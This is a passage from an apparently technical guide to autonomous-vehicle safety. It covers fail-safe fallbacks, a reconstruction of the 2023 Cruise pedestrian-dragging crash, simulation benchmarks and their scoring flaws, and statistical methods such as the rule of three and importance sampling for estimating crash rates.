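When an ADS can't continue, it performs a fallback that ends in the minimal risk condition. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* defines a fail-safe policy by requiring that, for some finite number of steps $K$,

$$x_k \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}} \text{ for } 0 \le k \le K, \qquad x_k \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{MRC}} \text{ for } k \ge K$$

The car's state $x_k$ must stay safe on the way to the stop and then remain in the set of minimal-risk states. The mathematics doesn't define this set, so engineers have to decide which states belong in it, taking into account that a stopped car isn't always safe.

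On a motorway, traffic approaches a stopped car at high speed. *Automated vehicles* (2026) says that stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe, and that a car which does so should strongly favour rejoining the traffic or reaching the hard shoulder. Moving off again is also risky, because by then other drivers expect the car to stay where it is.

In cities, the usual problem is obstruction. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. San Francisco's transport agency complained in 2023 of repeated unplanned stops in front of buses and trams. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as designed, but some partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, a robotaxi in Austin stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew. Stops like these can cause harm without a collision.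 The list can't show how common they are because it contains only reported incidents.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi without passengers hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise commissioned. He advises readers to assume that those reports present the company as favourably as possible.

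The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a pedestrian started to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | She steps onto the crosswalk. The robotaxi is travelling at 9 km/h and accelerating |
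| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It has reached 22 km/h |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.41 s | The robotaxi's collision checker predicts a collision |
| −0.25 s | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It sets off to pull over |
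| 8.8 s | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 m |

The planner accelerated towards a person in its lane because a learned model correctly predicted that she would be gone in time. The software had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for how a collision could affect its own lane.

The check then reacted too late, since the car would have avoided her completely if it had begun braking when she entered its lane. The robotaxi covered about 4.4 of the 6.6 metres in the 0.53 seconds before the software sent the commands. The software had mostly stopped classifying her as a pedestrian by then, but a simple obstacle check still made the car brake because something was occupying the road.

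The fallback did further harm. The software classified the collision as a side impact and, a twentieth of a second after the car stopped, began to pull over. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car hit her, and got its own location wrong (Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*). A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so this was an operational safety problem.

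The pullover could have continued for up to 30 metres. It ended early because her body resisted the car's movement, a front wheel spun, and the software detected that the car wasn't moving as commanded. That check didn't use object recognition, so it still worked when the car's perception of its surroundings was wrong.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see what had happened, but the car was already moving. Koopman thinks a short wait for remote staff is justified after any detected collision, even if the car blocks traffic. Waiting would have delayed other drivers by perhaps a minute. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly. On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. One reason it gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting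 the day after the crash (Cruise).

### Matching the fallback to the cause

A single fallback for every problem will sometimes be the wrong one. Pulling over is sensible when a sensor fails and terrible when someone is under the car. A robotaxi service could define its fallbacks along these lines:

| Cause | What the car does | When it may move again |
|---|---|---|
| The check rejects a trajectory, but everything works | Follows the last verified trajectory | As soon as a new trajectory passes |
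| Snow or another ODD limit is approaching | Leaves the traffic lane at a place chosen in advance | When conditions are back within the ODD |
| One sensor fails | Slows down and pulls over using the others | After an inspection |
| The main computer fails | Brakes gently on a backup computer, with hazard lights on | After recovery by a crew |
| The car has hit something that may be a person | Stops and stays there | When a human has confirmed that nobody is near or under it |

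The last row has to take priority over the others, including any rule about clearing the lane. It also has to apply when the car is unsure what it hit, since the Cruise robotaxi would not have reported a pedestrian under its wheels.

The company must also plan for many cars using the same fallback at once. Tandon and colleagues describe about ten robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. If a network fault stops 100 cars, and five remote operators each spend two minutes per car, the last car waits 40 minutes. The fallback therefore has to leave most of the cars where they can stay that long.

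## Testing in simulation with traffic that reacts

The planner, the run-time check and the fallback also have to work together in traffic where some people don't cooperate. A team can't safely arrange that on a public road, but it can simulate as many uncooperative drivers as it wants, provided the software that moves everyone except the ego vehicle makes them behave that way.

### Four kinds of simulated traffic

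Suppose a recording shows a driver turning across the path of an oncoming car, which slows down. An optimistic planner attempts the same turn a second later, when the gap is shorter.

An open-loop test measures how far the planner's trajectory lies from the recorded one, without ever carrying it out. The measure is usually an average distance in metres, called the L2 error. A plan that ends 3 metres behind the recorded position gets the same error as one that ends 3 metres ahead of it, even if only one leaves the car in the oncoming lane.

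In log replay, the ego vehicle moves freely but all other traffic repeats the recording. This can make the test too easy. An oncoming car that slowed to let the recorded car turn will slow at the same moment in replay, even if the ego vehicle has not started to turn. Replay can also be too harsh. If the ego vehicle stops where the recorded car kept going, the car behind will drive into it.

Rule-based traffic reacts, usually through the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula. A car at speed $v$, with a gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead and a closing speed $\Delta v$, accelerates at

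$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

where $v_0$ is its desired speed, $s_0$ its minimum gap, $T$ its preferred time gap, $a$ its maximum acceleration and $b$ its comfortable braking. The formula reacts only to the vehicle ahead, so the oncoming car ignores the ego vehicle until it is in the lane. Then the car brakes with no reaction time. Say the ego vehicle pulls into a lane at 5 m/s, 15 metres ahead of an IDM car doing 50 km/h. With typical settings ($a$ = 1 m/s², $b$ = 2 m/s², $T$ = 1.5 s, $s_0$ = 2 m), the formula demands braking at nearly 20 m/s², about twice what tyres allow. Unless the simulator caps that value, a planner that cuts in recklessly will get away with it.

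Learned traffic agents are networks trained on recorded traffic to move each road user in response to the others. They can yield, steer around an obstacle or change lanes, and a tester can sample a different response each time.

### How well open-loop scores predict driving

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop and closed-loop results for the same planners. It reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between L2 error and CARLA driving score for seven planners, but the figures in its table give −0.14. If L2 error predicted the ranking perfectly, the correlation would be −1. With so few planners, neither value is distinguishable from zero. UniAD, an end-to-end planner, had the smallest error (0.73 metres) and the second-lowest driving score.

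NAVSIM, a benchmark built on real camera recordings, uses a better open-loop score. It takes one four-second plan and calculates

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC drops if the plan causes a collision, and DAC drops if it leaves the drivable area. TTC stands for time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. Across eight planners, the rank correlation between this score and the closed-loop score on Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA routes, was 0.90. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone. It was only 0.45 for the collision term, partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it.

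This makes the NAVSIM score useful for discarding weak planners early, but it only predicts a score in another simulator. SafeDrive, one of the exceptions, had the best collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision results of the eight planners but came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but that explanation is doubtful because the closed-loop scores in this comparison follow a protocol that reports speed separately.

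*DriveE2E* (2025) found that even L2 error agreed somewhat with driving performance on a more varied set of scenes. The planner with the largest error also drove worst, but the one with the smallest error did not drive best.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives structural reasons for the disagreement. Open-loop tests only include situations that the recorded driver reached, so the planner never has to recover from its own mistakes. They often penalise valid alternatives, such as waiting where the human went, and they leave out other people's reactions. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for motorway roadworks, adds that replay fixes the car's progress in advance, so it can't show whether a planner trades safety for speed. In its closed-loop tests, two planners' driving scores differed by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, although one drove more aggressively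 and the other committed proportionally fewer infractions.

### What the main benchmarks measure

A result in CARLA depends on the routes and scoring rules that a tester adds. The other four names in the table are benchmarks with their own scenes. *CaRL* (2025) provides the nuPlan results, *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) the Bench2Drive result, and *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) the sim-agents result. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the second version of NAVSIM.

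| Name | What it tests | Other road users | A recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | One 4-second plan from real camera images | Replay; in version 2, vehicles follow IDM and pedestrians replay | 93.5 out of 100 (DriveSuprim, version 1) |
| nuPlan | 15 seconds of driving from real logs, without camera images | Replay or IDM | Over 92 in both (PDM-Closed, rule-based); 91.3 and 90.6 (CaRL, learned) |
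| CARLA | Driving on any chosen route, with synthetic sensors | Rule-based traffic and scripted hazards | 65.9 out of 100 (Hydra-NeXt, on Bench2Drive's routes) |
| Bench2Drive | 220 short CARLA routes, each with a difficult situation | As in CARLA | 94.5 out of 100 (TFv6) |
| Waymo sim agents | The traffic agents themselves, over 8 seconds | Supplied by the entrant | 0.7865 (AutoWorld) |

Written out for $n$ routes, the CARLA driving score mentioned earlier is

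$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{RC}_i \prod_j p_{ij}$$

RC is the percentage of a route completed, and each infraction multiplies the score by a factor $p$, which is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for driving too slowly. A planner that finishes every route but gets one slow-driving penalty on each scores 70. A planner that finishes every route and never drives too slowly also scores 70 if it hits one vehicle on three routes out of four. A team that selects planners by this score may well favor overly optimistic ones. Bench2Drive's own rules leave slow driving out of the driving score, so another metric has to capture over-caution. Leaving it out raised Hydra-NeXt's score from 65.9 to 73.9.

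Aghajanzadeh and colleagues re-ran eight planners on all 220 routes and found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measured time spent standing still. The correlation between the score and time spent standing still was 0.97. UniAD and VAD, another older end-to-end planner, stood still for almost half the time and had the two highest comfort scores. Scoring comfort by distance driven reduced the correlation to 0.06.

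They also found that the benchmark's default controller sometimes replaced the planner's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. On a ten-route subset, switching this off cut UniAD's score from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A baseline that ignored its sensors and drove at a constant 5 m/s scored 48.6 with the default controller. Any team building its own test should include a baseline like that, because a score close to the baseline's is weak evidence of how a planner handles traffic.

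### Learned traffic and the realism score

Changing the simulated traffic can change which planner scores highest. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with learned agents near the ego vehicle and re-tested a range of planners. The scores below are out of 100.

| Planner | Random scenes, IDM | Random scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, IDM | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
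|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |

On the hard scenes, the rule-based planner scores six points higher than Diffusion-Planner in IDM traffic but eight points lower in learned traffic. Peng and colleagues conclude that learned traffic gives a fairer assessment. This is plausible for ordinary driving, since their agents matched the recorded distribution of times to collision much better than IDM did.

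IDM traffic can be a harder test than learned traffic. The IDM cars forced their way through junctions where the learned agents yielded. With the same planner, the ego vehicle's collision rate was 2.33% in IDM traffic and 1.45% in learned traffic. Agents that learned from the planner's own recordings also reintroduce the shared patience described in the safety case.

The Waymo sim-agents benchmark measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, an entrant receives one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 possible futures for every road user in the scene. The benchmark software uses these futures to estimate a distribution for each of several features, such as speed, distance to the nearest object and distance to the road edge, then calculates how likely the recorded future is under each distribution. The score is a weighted average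 of these likelihoods.

*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists the 2025 rankings, in which constant-velocity traffic scored 0.399 and the best model scored 0.786. The recorded futures themselves would score 0.833. AutoWorld's score of 0.7865 is 0.0001 above the next model in its own comparison, so the order of the top models means very little. Waymo is not running a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboard remains open (Waymo's *Challenges*).

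The score is also a poor guide to rare behaviour. Each scene has only one recorded future, so a model that never generates the one driver in a hundred who refuses to yield loses points in only about one relevant scene in a hundred. Even a perfect model has a 72% chance of producing no such driver in 32 draws. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, the traffic model with the highest realism score, 0.755, had a worse collision rate than self-play agents that scored 0.725. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) points out that the benchmark scores only selected road users. The paper adds collision and off-road rates for all moving road users.

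Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested how traffic agents cope with a car they don't control. An ego vehicle driven by the same rule-based planner collided with other road users at a rate of 34.5% in traffic from an earlier model, Nexus, and 10.5% in AutoWorld's traffic. Since the planner was the same, most of the collisions in Nexus's traffic must be due to the traffic. The agents also hit each other, at rates of 22.0% and 8.9% respectively. Testers should report the rate of collisions between agents with every result, because it shows how much of the danger comes from agents that drive badly.

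### When the test itself is optimistic

If simulated drivers yield more readily than real ones, testing can miss that a planner is too optimistic about other drivers yielding. Suppose that 10% of real oncoming drivers keep their speed when a car turns into a certain gap, but only 1% of simulated ones do. If a planner crashes whenever the oncoming driver keeps their speed, its simulated crash rate will be ten times too low. Running more simulations will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

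Fixed traffic causes a different error. *LANTERN* (2026), a benchmark built on Bench2Drive, runs the background traffic with a single random seed and scripts the hazards. Its pedestrian, for example, always crosses at 3 m/s. The background cars react but the hazards mostly don't, which may explain why Peng and colleagues list Bench2Drive as non-reactive while Wang and colleagues call its traffic reactive. A fixed script makes results easy to repeat, but even a thousand repeats test only one version of the other driver's behaviour, and developers who see the results can tune the planner to that version. LANTERN also runs a copy of each scenario without the hazard, which is a useful control because a planner that brakes in both copies is not responding to the hazard.

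Varying how simulated traffic behaves can quickly expose a planner's assumptions. *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* (2025) used a search algorithm to find behaviour that would make a planner fail if it assumed other cars keep their speed and lane. In two cases the search made the other car brake, and the planner's car ran into the back of it. In another, the other car overtook and merged in front. These manoeuvres are ordinary, but a test in which traffic kept its speed and lane would not have included them.

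### The NeuroNCAP study of October 2026

NeuroNCAP is a closed-loop test with photorealistic images, in which the ego vehicle meets a stationary car, an oncoming car or a car from the side. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) used it in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* to find out why two camera-based planners crash. DiffusionDrive had a collision rate of 37.5% and SparseDrive 28.0%.

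DiffusionDrive's perception had detected the other car in 95.9% of its collisions, and SparseDrive's had done so in 95.8%. DiffusionDrive detected and still hit the other car in 7% of stationary scenarios, 53% of frontal ones and 50% of side ones, so these failures occurred mainly with moving cars. The researchers counted a car as detected if it appeared in at least half of the relevant observations. A stricter threshold of 70% lowers DiffusionDrive's share to 89.3%, which still supports the conclusion that better detection alone would prevent few of these crashes. "Planning failure" here also includes wrong predictions of where the other car would go, and the study did not test whether the planners predicted that the car would give way.

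Seyam and colleagues then generated dangerous scenes for each planner. Rendering video during the search would have been far too slow, so they copied the planner's decision network and trained a small adapter to feed the copy object positions instead of images. They could then calculate how to change another car's acceleration and steering to bring it closer to a collision. For each attack, a separate solver searched for an escape route with at least 4 metres of clearance after a one-second delay. The researchers discarded the 15% of attacks for which it found none. For each planner, they rendered 50 of the remaining scenes as video and fine-tuned the decision network on a mix of these scenes and ordinary driving.

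| Fine-tuning data | DiffusionDrive collisions | SparseDrive collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| Scripted dangerous scenes | 34.3% | 17.9% |
| Scenes generated against the other planner | 30.8% | 15.7% |
| Scenes generated against the same planner | 19.2% | 12.2% |

DiffusionDrive kept only 6.7 points of its 18.3-point gain when it was trained on SparseDrive's scenes, while SparseDrive kept 12.3 of its 15.8 points when it was trained on DiffusionDrive's. Two planners are too few to show which result is typical. A team should assume that a library of dangerous scenes may miss a new planner's weaknesses, and search again after each major retraining. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the planner is safe, because the copy of DiffusionDrive predicted only 54% of the real planner's collisions on ordinary test data.

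The same study gives a controlled example of how open-loop scores can mislead a developer. Training DiffusionDrive on another set of scenes cut its open-loop collision rate from 1.67% to 0.63%, but its closed-loop collision rate was 38.8%, no better than before.

NeuroNCAP is a weak test of over-caution. In a side experiment, DiffusionDrive had a collision rate of 33.1% when trained to brake as hard as possible in every scripted scene, close to the 30.8% it had when trained on solved escapes. Seyam and colleagues explain that stopping usually works when there is one dangerous car and no cross traffic. Their scenes contained no pedestrians or cyclists.

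### A protocol with repeated draws

The remedy for fixed traffic is to hold the scene still and redraw the people in it. A team could do this as follows:

1. Choose scenes from across the ODD and fix the map, the starting positions and speeds, and the weather.
2. Draw the other road users' behaviour 200 times per scene. Vary what the ego vehicle can't observe, such as whether a driver intends to yield, how fast they react and whether someone is hidden behind a van. Give every planner the same 200 draws, so that none gets easier traffic.
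3. Take the behaviour from more than one source. Learned agents can supply ordinary driving, while roadside measurements and crash reconstructions supply drivers who don't cooperate.
4. Run the complete software at its real speed, then repeat the runs with the run-time check switched off. Otherwise a good check can hide an optimistic planner.
5. For each scene, report the distribution of returns, the mean, the average of the worst tenth, the number of crashes and the gaps accepted.
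6. Report over-caution in separate columns, as the time spent waiting while a safe gap was available and the share of runs in which the car never completed the manoeuvre.

With $N$ returns sorted from worst to best, the average of the worst tenth is

$$\frac{10}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N/10} R_{(k)}$$

which is the CVaR from earlier with $\alpha$ at 10%. With 200 draws it averages 20 runs, whereas with 32 it would rest on about three. The team should calculate it within each scene. If it pools all the runs first, the worst tenth may come entirely from a few difficult junctions and hide a planner that gambles at easy ones.

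Suppose two planners each make an unprotected turn in 200 simulated runs. A quick turn earns 20 points, a slower one earns fewer, and a crash loses 100. The optimistic planner turns at once and crashes in the 5% of runs where the oncoming driver keeps going. The careful planner edges forward first and has to wait in 20% of runs.

| | Optimistic planner | Careful planner |
|---|---|---|
| Results of 200 runs | 190 at 20 points, 10 at −100 | 160 at 15 points, 40 at 10 |
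| Mean | 14 | 14 |
| Median | 20 | 15 |
| Average of the worst tenth | −40 | 10 |
| Crashes | 10 | 0 |

The two planners have identical means, and the one that crashes has the better median. Only the tail and the crash count rank them correctly. The careful planner had no crashes in this test, but its true crash rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, so the test can't establish the rates that a safety case needs. Measuring very rare crashes requires the sampling methods in the next section.

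If uncooperative drivers appear a fifth as often in the simulation, the optimistic planner crashes in 1% of draws and averages 18.8, while the careful planner waits in 4% and averages 14.8. The two planners no longer tie, and the dangerous one scores clearly higher.

A planner that never turns would score 0 in every run, including its worst tenth, which is far better than −40. Waiting therefore needs its own columns, as SPLT's stationary runs in Li and colleagues' CARLA tests showed.

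### Showing that the simulator deserves belief

Paired runs, in which the same software meets the same situation in the simulator and on a track, are the most direct evidence of the simulator's credibility, which the UN rules require. On the track, a remotely controlled car can take the place of the oncoming driver and follow the same speed profile as the simulated car. The team should run the simulation first and record its predictions, so that nobody can adjust the simulator to fit the track results.

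The comparison between simulated and real runs covers when the ego vehicle started to brake, which gaps it accepted and how close it came to the other car. Small differences matter because a simulated car that begins braking 0.3 seconds earlier than the real one at 50 km/h has about 4 metres more room to stop. The worst tenth of runs needs a separate comparison, since a simulator can match the average without reproducing the occasional late detection.

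The team needs road data to check whether simulated drivers behave like real ones, because the other car on a test track follows instructions. The team can measure how often real drivers slow down for each length of gap and compare that with the simulator, checking the shortest gaps separately. If 30% of 100 observed drivers didn't slow down, the true share could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%, so the team should run its tests with about 39% of simulated drivers not slowing down.

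*TreeIRL* (2025) shows one way to move from simulation to the road. Researchers tested planners on 7,051 nuPlan scenarios and a smaller set of difficult cut-ins, and used a second simulator with detailed vehicle physics. They then drove the four most promising planners in Las Vegas traffic with a safety driver. On the road they recorded front and rear collisions, the smallest time gap to the car ahead, and each time the distance to that car fell below 1.5 metres. A team can calculate the same measures in its simulator and check whether the planners rank in the same order. A safety driver's takeover hides what the planner would have done next, so the team should replay those moments in simulation instead of counting them as successes.

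Sensor realism needs a separate check for any planner that works from images. *RECAST* (2026) kept the planner, the scenes, the background and the other car's intended movements the same, and changed only how the software drew that car. The share of runs without a collision rose from 22.2% to 63.0% (95% confidence interval for the difference: 26 to 56 percentage points). A planner's apparent safety can therefore depend on how well the simulator draws a car from an unfamiliar angle. A team can check for this by giving the planner real images and simulated copies of the same moments, then comparing the detections and the chosen trajectories.

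The simulator should also reproduce known failures. If the software release involved in the Phoenix collisions avoids the towed pickup in simulation, the simulator is missing whatever caused the collisions.

Finally, the team should keep a list of known gaps, each with its likely direction and a consequence for the release:

| Known gap | Likely effect on the result | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
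| Simulated drivers react instantly | Too few crashes after cut-ins | Adds measured reaction times and caps braking |
| No waving or eye contact | Uncertain | Collects road data at junctions where people wave each other through |
| Grip measured only on dry asphalt | Stopping distances too short in rain | Excludes rain from the ODD until wet track runs match |
| No spray or low sun in the images | Too few missed detections | Doesn't count simulated results for those conditions |
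| Agents that collide with each other | Too many crashes | Reviews each crash and reports the agents' own rate |

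## Estimating how often serious crashes will occur

A few hundred simulated turns can show that a planner crashes in 5% of difficult encounters, but a safety case also needs an overall rate, such as fewer than one death in ten million hours. Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet may have to drive for years to measure that rate directly. The alternative is to estimate it from simulations or from less serious events.

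### The rule of three

Suppose crashes of some kind happen independently, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The upper bound after a clean record is the rate at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no events in $n$ miles, the true rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

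US roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). A fleet would therefore have to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. One death would raise the required distance to 431 million miles, and two would raise it to 572 million.

The calculation became well known in 2016 through *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The report used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* recounts. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The report concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and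 injuries. The required distance also grows as human driving gets safer. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.02 for that period, which raises the distance to 294 million miles.

Estimating the rate of less serious crashes takes far fewer miles of driving. The first three rates below are Waymo's estimates for human drivers on the city streets where it operates, and the last is the national traffic death rate.

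| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles without an event needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 272 million |

### Showing a 20% improvement

A fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers will still have 0.88 deaths per 100 million miles, and the team has to show that the lower count isn't luck. Over $n$ miles, a fleet with death rate $\lambda_A$ expects $\lambda_A n$ deaths, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\lambda_A n}$. The upper bound on its count must stay below what human drivers, at rate $\lambda_H$, would have had:

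$$\lambda_A n + 1.645\sqrt{\lambda_A n} < \lambda_H n \quad\Rightarrow\quad n > \frac{1.645^2\,\lambda_A}{(\lambda_H-\lambda_A)^2}$$

This gives 4.9 billion miles, over which the fleet would have about 43 deaths, compared with 54 for human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes a similar figure, 5 billion miles, to RAND. Even at that distance, the fleet would have only a 50% chance of passing, because its actual number of deaths could be higher than the expected 43. It would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance.

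The 2020 paper criticizes such models for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little with 43 deaths but a lot for a much safer fleet. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula gives 77 million miles, but by the rule of three, even driving that distance without a death would not be enough.

### When the software changes

Strictly, miles driven are evidence only about the software version that drove them. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million by June 2026, an increase of roughly four million miles a week. At that pace, a version used for six weeks would cover about 23 million miles. Driving that far without a death would show only that its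 death rate is below 13 per 100 million miles, which is twelve times the national rate. The same distance would be enough to assess its serious-injury rate.

A team can give partial credit for miles driven before the planner was retrained. If it counts 250 million old miles at half weight and adds 23 million new ones, the total is equivalent to 148 million miles. Crash counts cannot justify the half weight, so the team has to support it by repeating its behavioural tests. If the retrained planner accepts shorter gaps in traffic, the old miles should count for little when estimating crashes at junctions.

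Waymo combines all its software releases in its published crash rates. It points out that most of the miles are recent and that splitting the data would reduce statistical power. The combined rate measures the service's effect on road safety so far, and Waymo relies on its safety case to judge each new release.

### Importance sampling

A simulator can make dangerous behaviour common and then correct for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a traffic situation $x$ on the road and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The crash probability is

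$$P(\text{crash}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

so each simulated crash counts with a weight of $p/q$. This is importance sampling.

Suppose one oncoming driver in 1,000 keeps their speed when the ego vehicle turns, and the planner crashes in 10% of those encounters and in no others. The true rate is one crash in 10,000 turns. Ordinary simulation would need about a million turns to produce 100 crashes, which gives a standard error of 10%. If the tester instead makes half the oncoming drivers keep their speed, 2,000 turns produce about 100 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate is

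$$\frac{100 \times 0.002}{2{,}000} = 10^{-4}$$

The answer is the same, with about the same precision, from 500 times fewer runs.

The method works badly if the tester has made the wrong behaviour common in the simulation. Suppose the planner also crashes in one of every 5,000 turns where the oncoming driver slows down, perhaps because of a cyclist. The true crash rate is then three times as high, but there is an 82% chance that none of the 1,000 simulated turns with a driver who slows down includes such a crash. If none does, the estimate will look precise but be only a third of the true rate.

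Long scenarios are also difficult because the weight is the product of one ratio per time step. If the test slightly changes the probability of each of 100 steps, giving a ratio of 1.1 each time, the weight reaches nearly 14,000, and a few runs dominate the estimate.

### Adaptive stress testing and dense reinforcement learning

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way to fail. Researchers developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance software and later applied it to cars. A reinforcement-learning program controls the other road users and sensor errors, and looks for a sequence of disturbances $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that solves

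$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to a crash}$$

where $s_t$ is the simulated situation at step $t$. A crash that needs one inattentive driver therefore ranks above one that needs an inattentive driver and a hidden pedestrian. The result is a plausible failure that engineers can study and fix. It isn't a crash rate, because many less likely failures may add up to a greater risk than the most likely one.

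Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined a learned adversary with importance sampling in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. In their simulation, the surrounding cars usually drive as people do in recordings, but at selected moments one of them may make a dangerous manoeuvre, with a probability set by a trained neural network. Nearly all driving is uneventful and would obscure the network's training signal, so they removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. Because only a few moments differ from normal traffic, the importance-sampling weights stay manageable.

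They report that this method estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. They also ran it with a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks, with simulated traffic around it. A 10,000-fold speed-up would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to 27,500.

Researchers have more recently tried to cover many kinds of failure at once. Delecki and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train a diffusion model to generate varied failures, whereas a simple search might keep finding the same one. Seyam and colleagues' attacks on two driving planners also help find weaknesses, but the attacks have no assigned probabilities, so they can't be used to estimate a crash rate.

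These speed-ups all depend on $p$, the traffic model's estimate of how often people behave in each way. If the model understates tenfold how often drivers keep their speed, the importance-sampling estimate is ten times too low, as it would be in ordinary simulation. Dense reinforcement learning has the same error because it uses the same kind of weights. Adaptive stress testing would rank the crash too low and might report a less relevant one first. If the model gives the behaviour a probability of zero, adaptive stress testing never selects it, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Importance sampling gives any crash that requires the behaviour zero weight, even if the crash happens in every test run.

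A team can check how much the assumed frequency affects the estimate by reweighting the existing simulation results. In the example, changing the frequency to one in 100 raises each crash's weight to 0.02 and the estimated rate to one in 1,000 turns. Roadside observation can then narrow the range of plausible frequencies. By the rule of three, the team would have to observe about 3,000 comparable turns in which no driver kept their speed before it could assume a frequency below one in 1,000.

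### Near misses and extreme-value models

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and a fleet can record them without simulating road users. A common measure of near misses at junctions is post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, with zero meaning a collision.

Extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods, extrapolates from the near misses to the crashes. Suppose the team counts every encounter with a post-encroachment time below 1.5 seconds. For a high enough threshold, theory predicts that the probability of such an encounter reaching zero is roughly

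$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{near miss}) = \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{1.5}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

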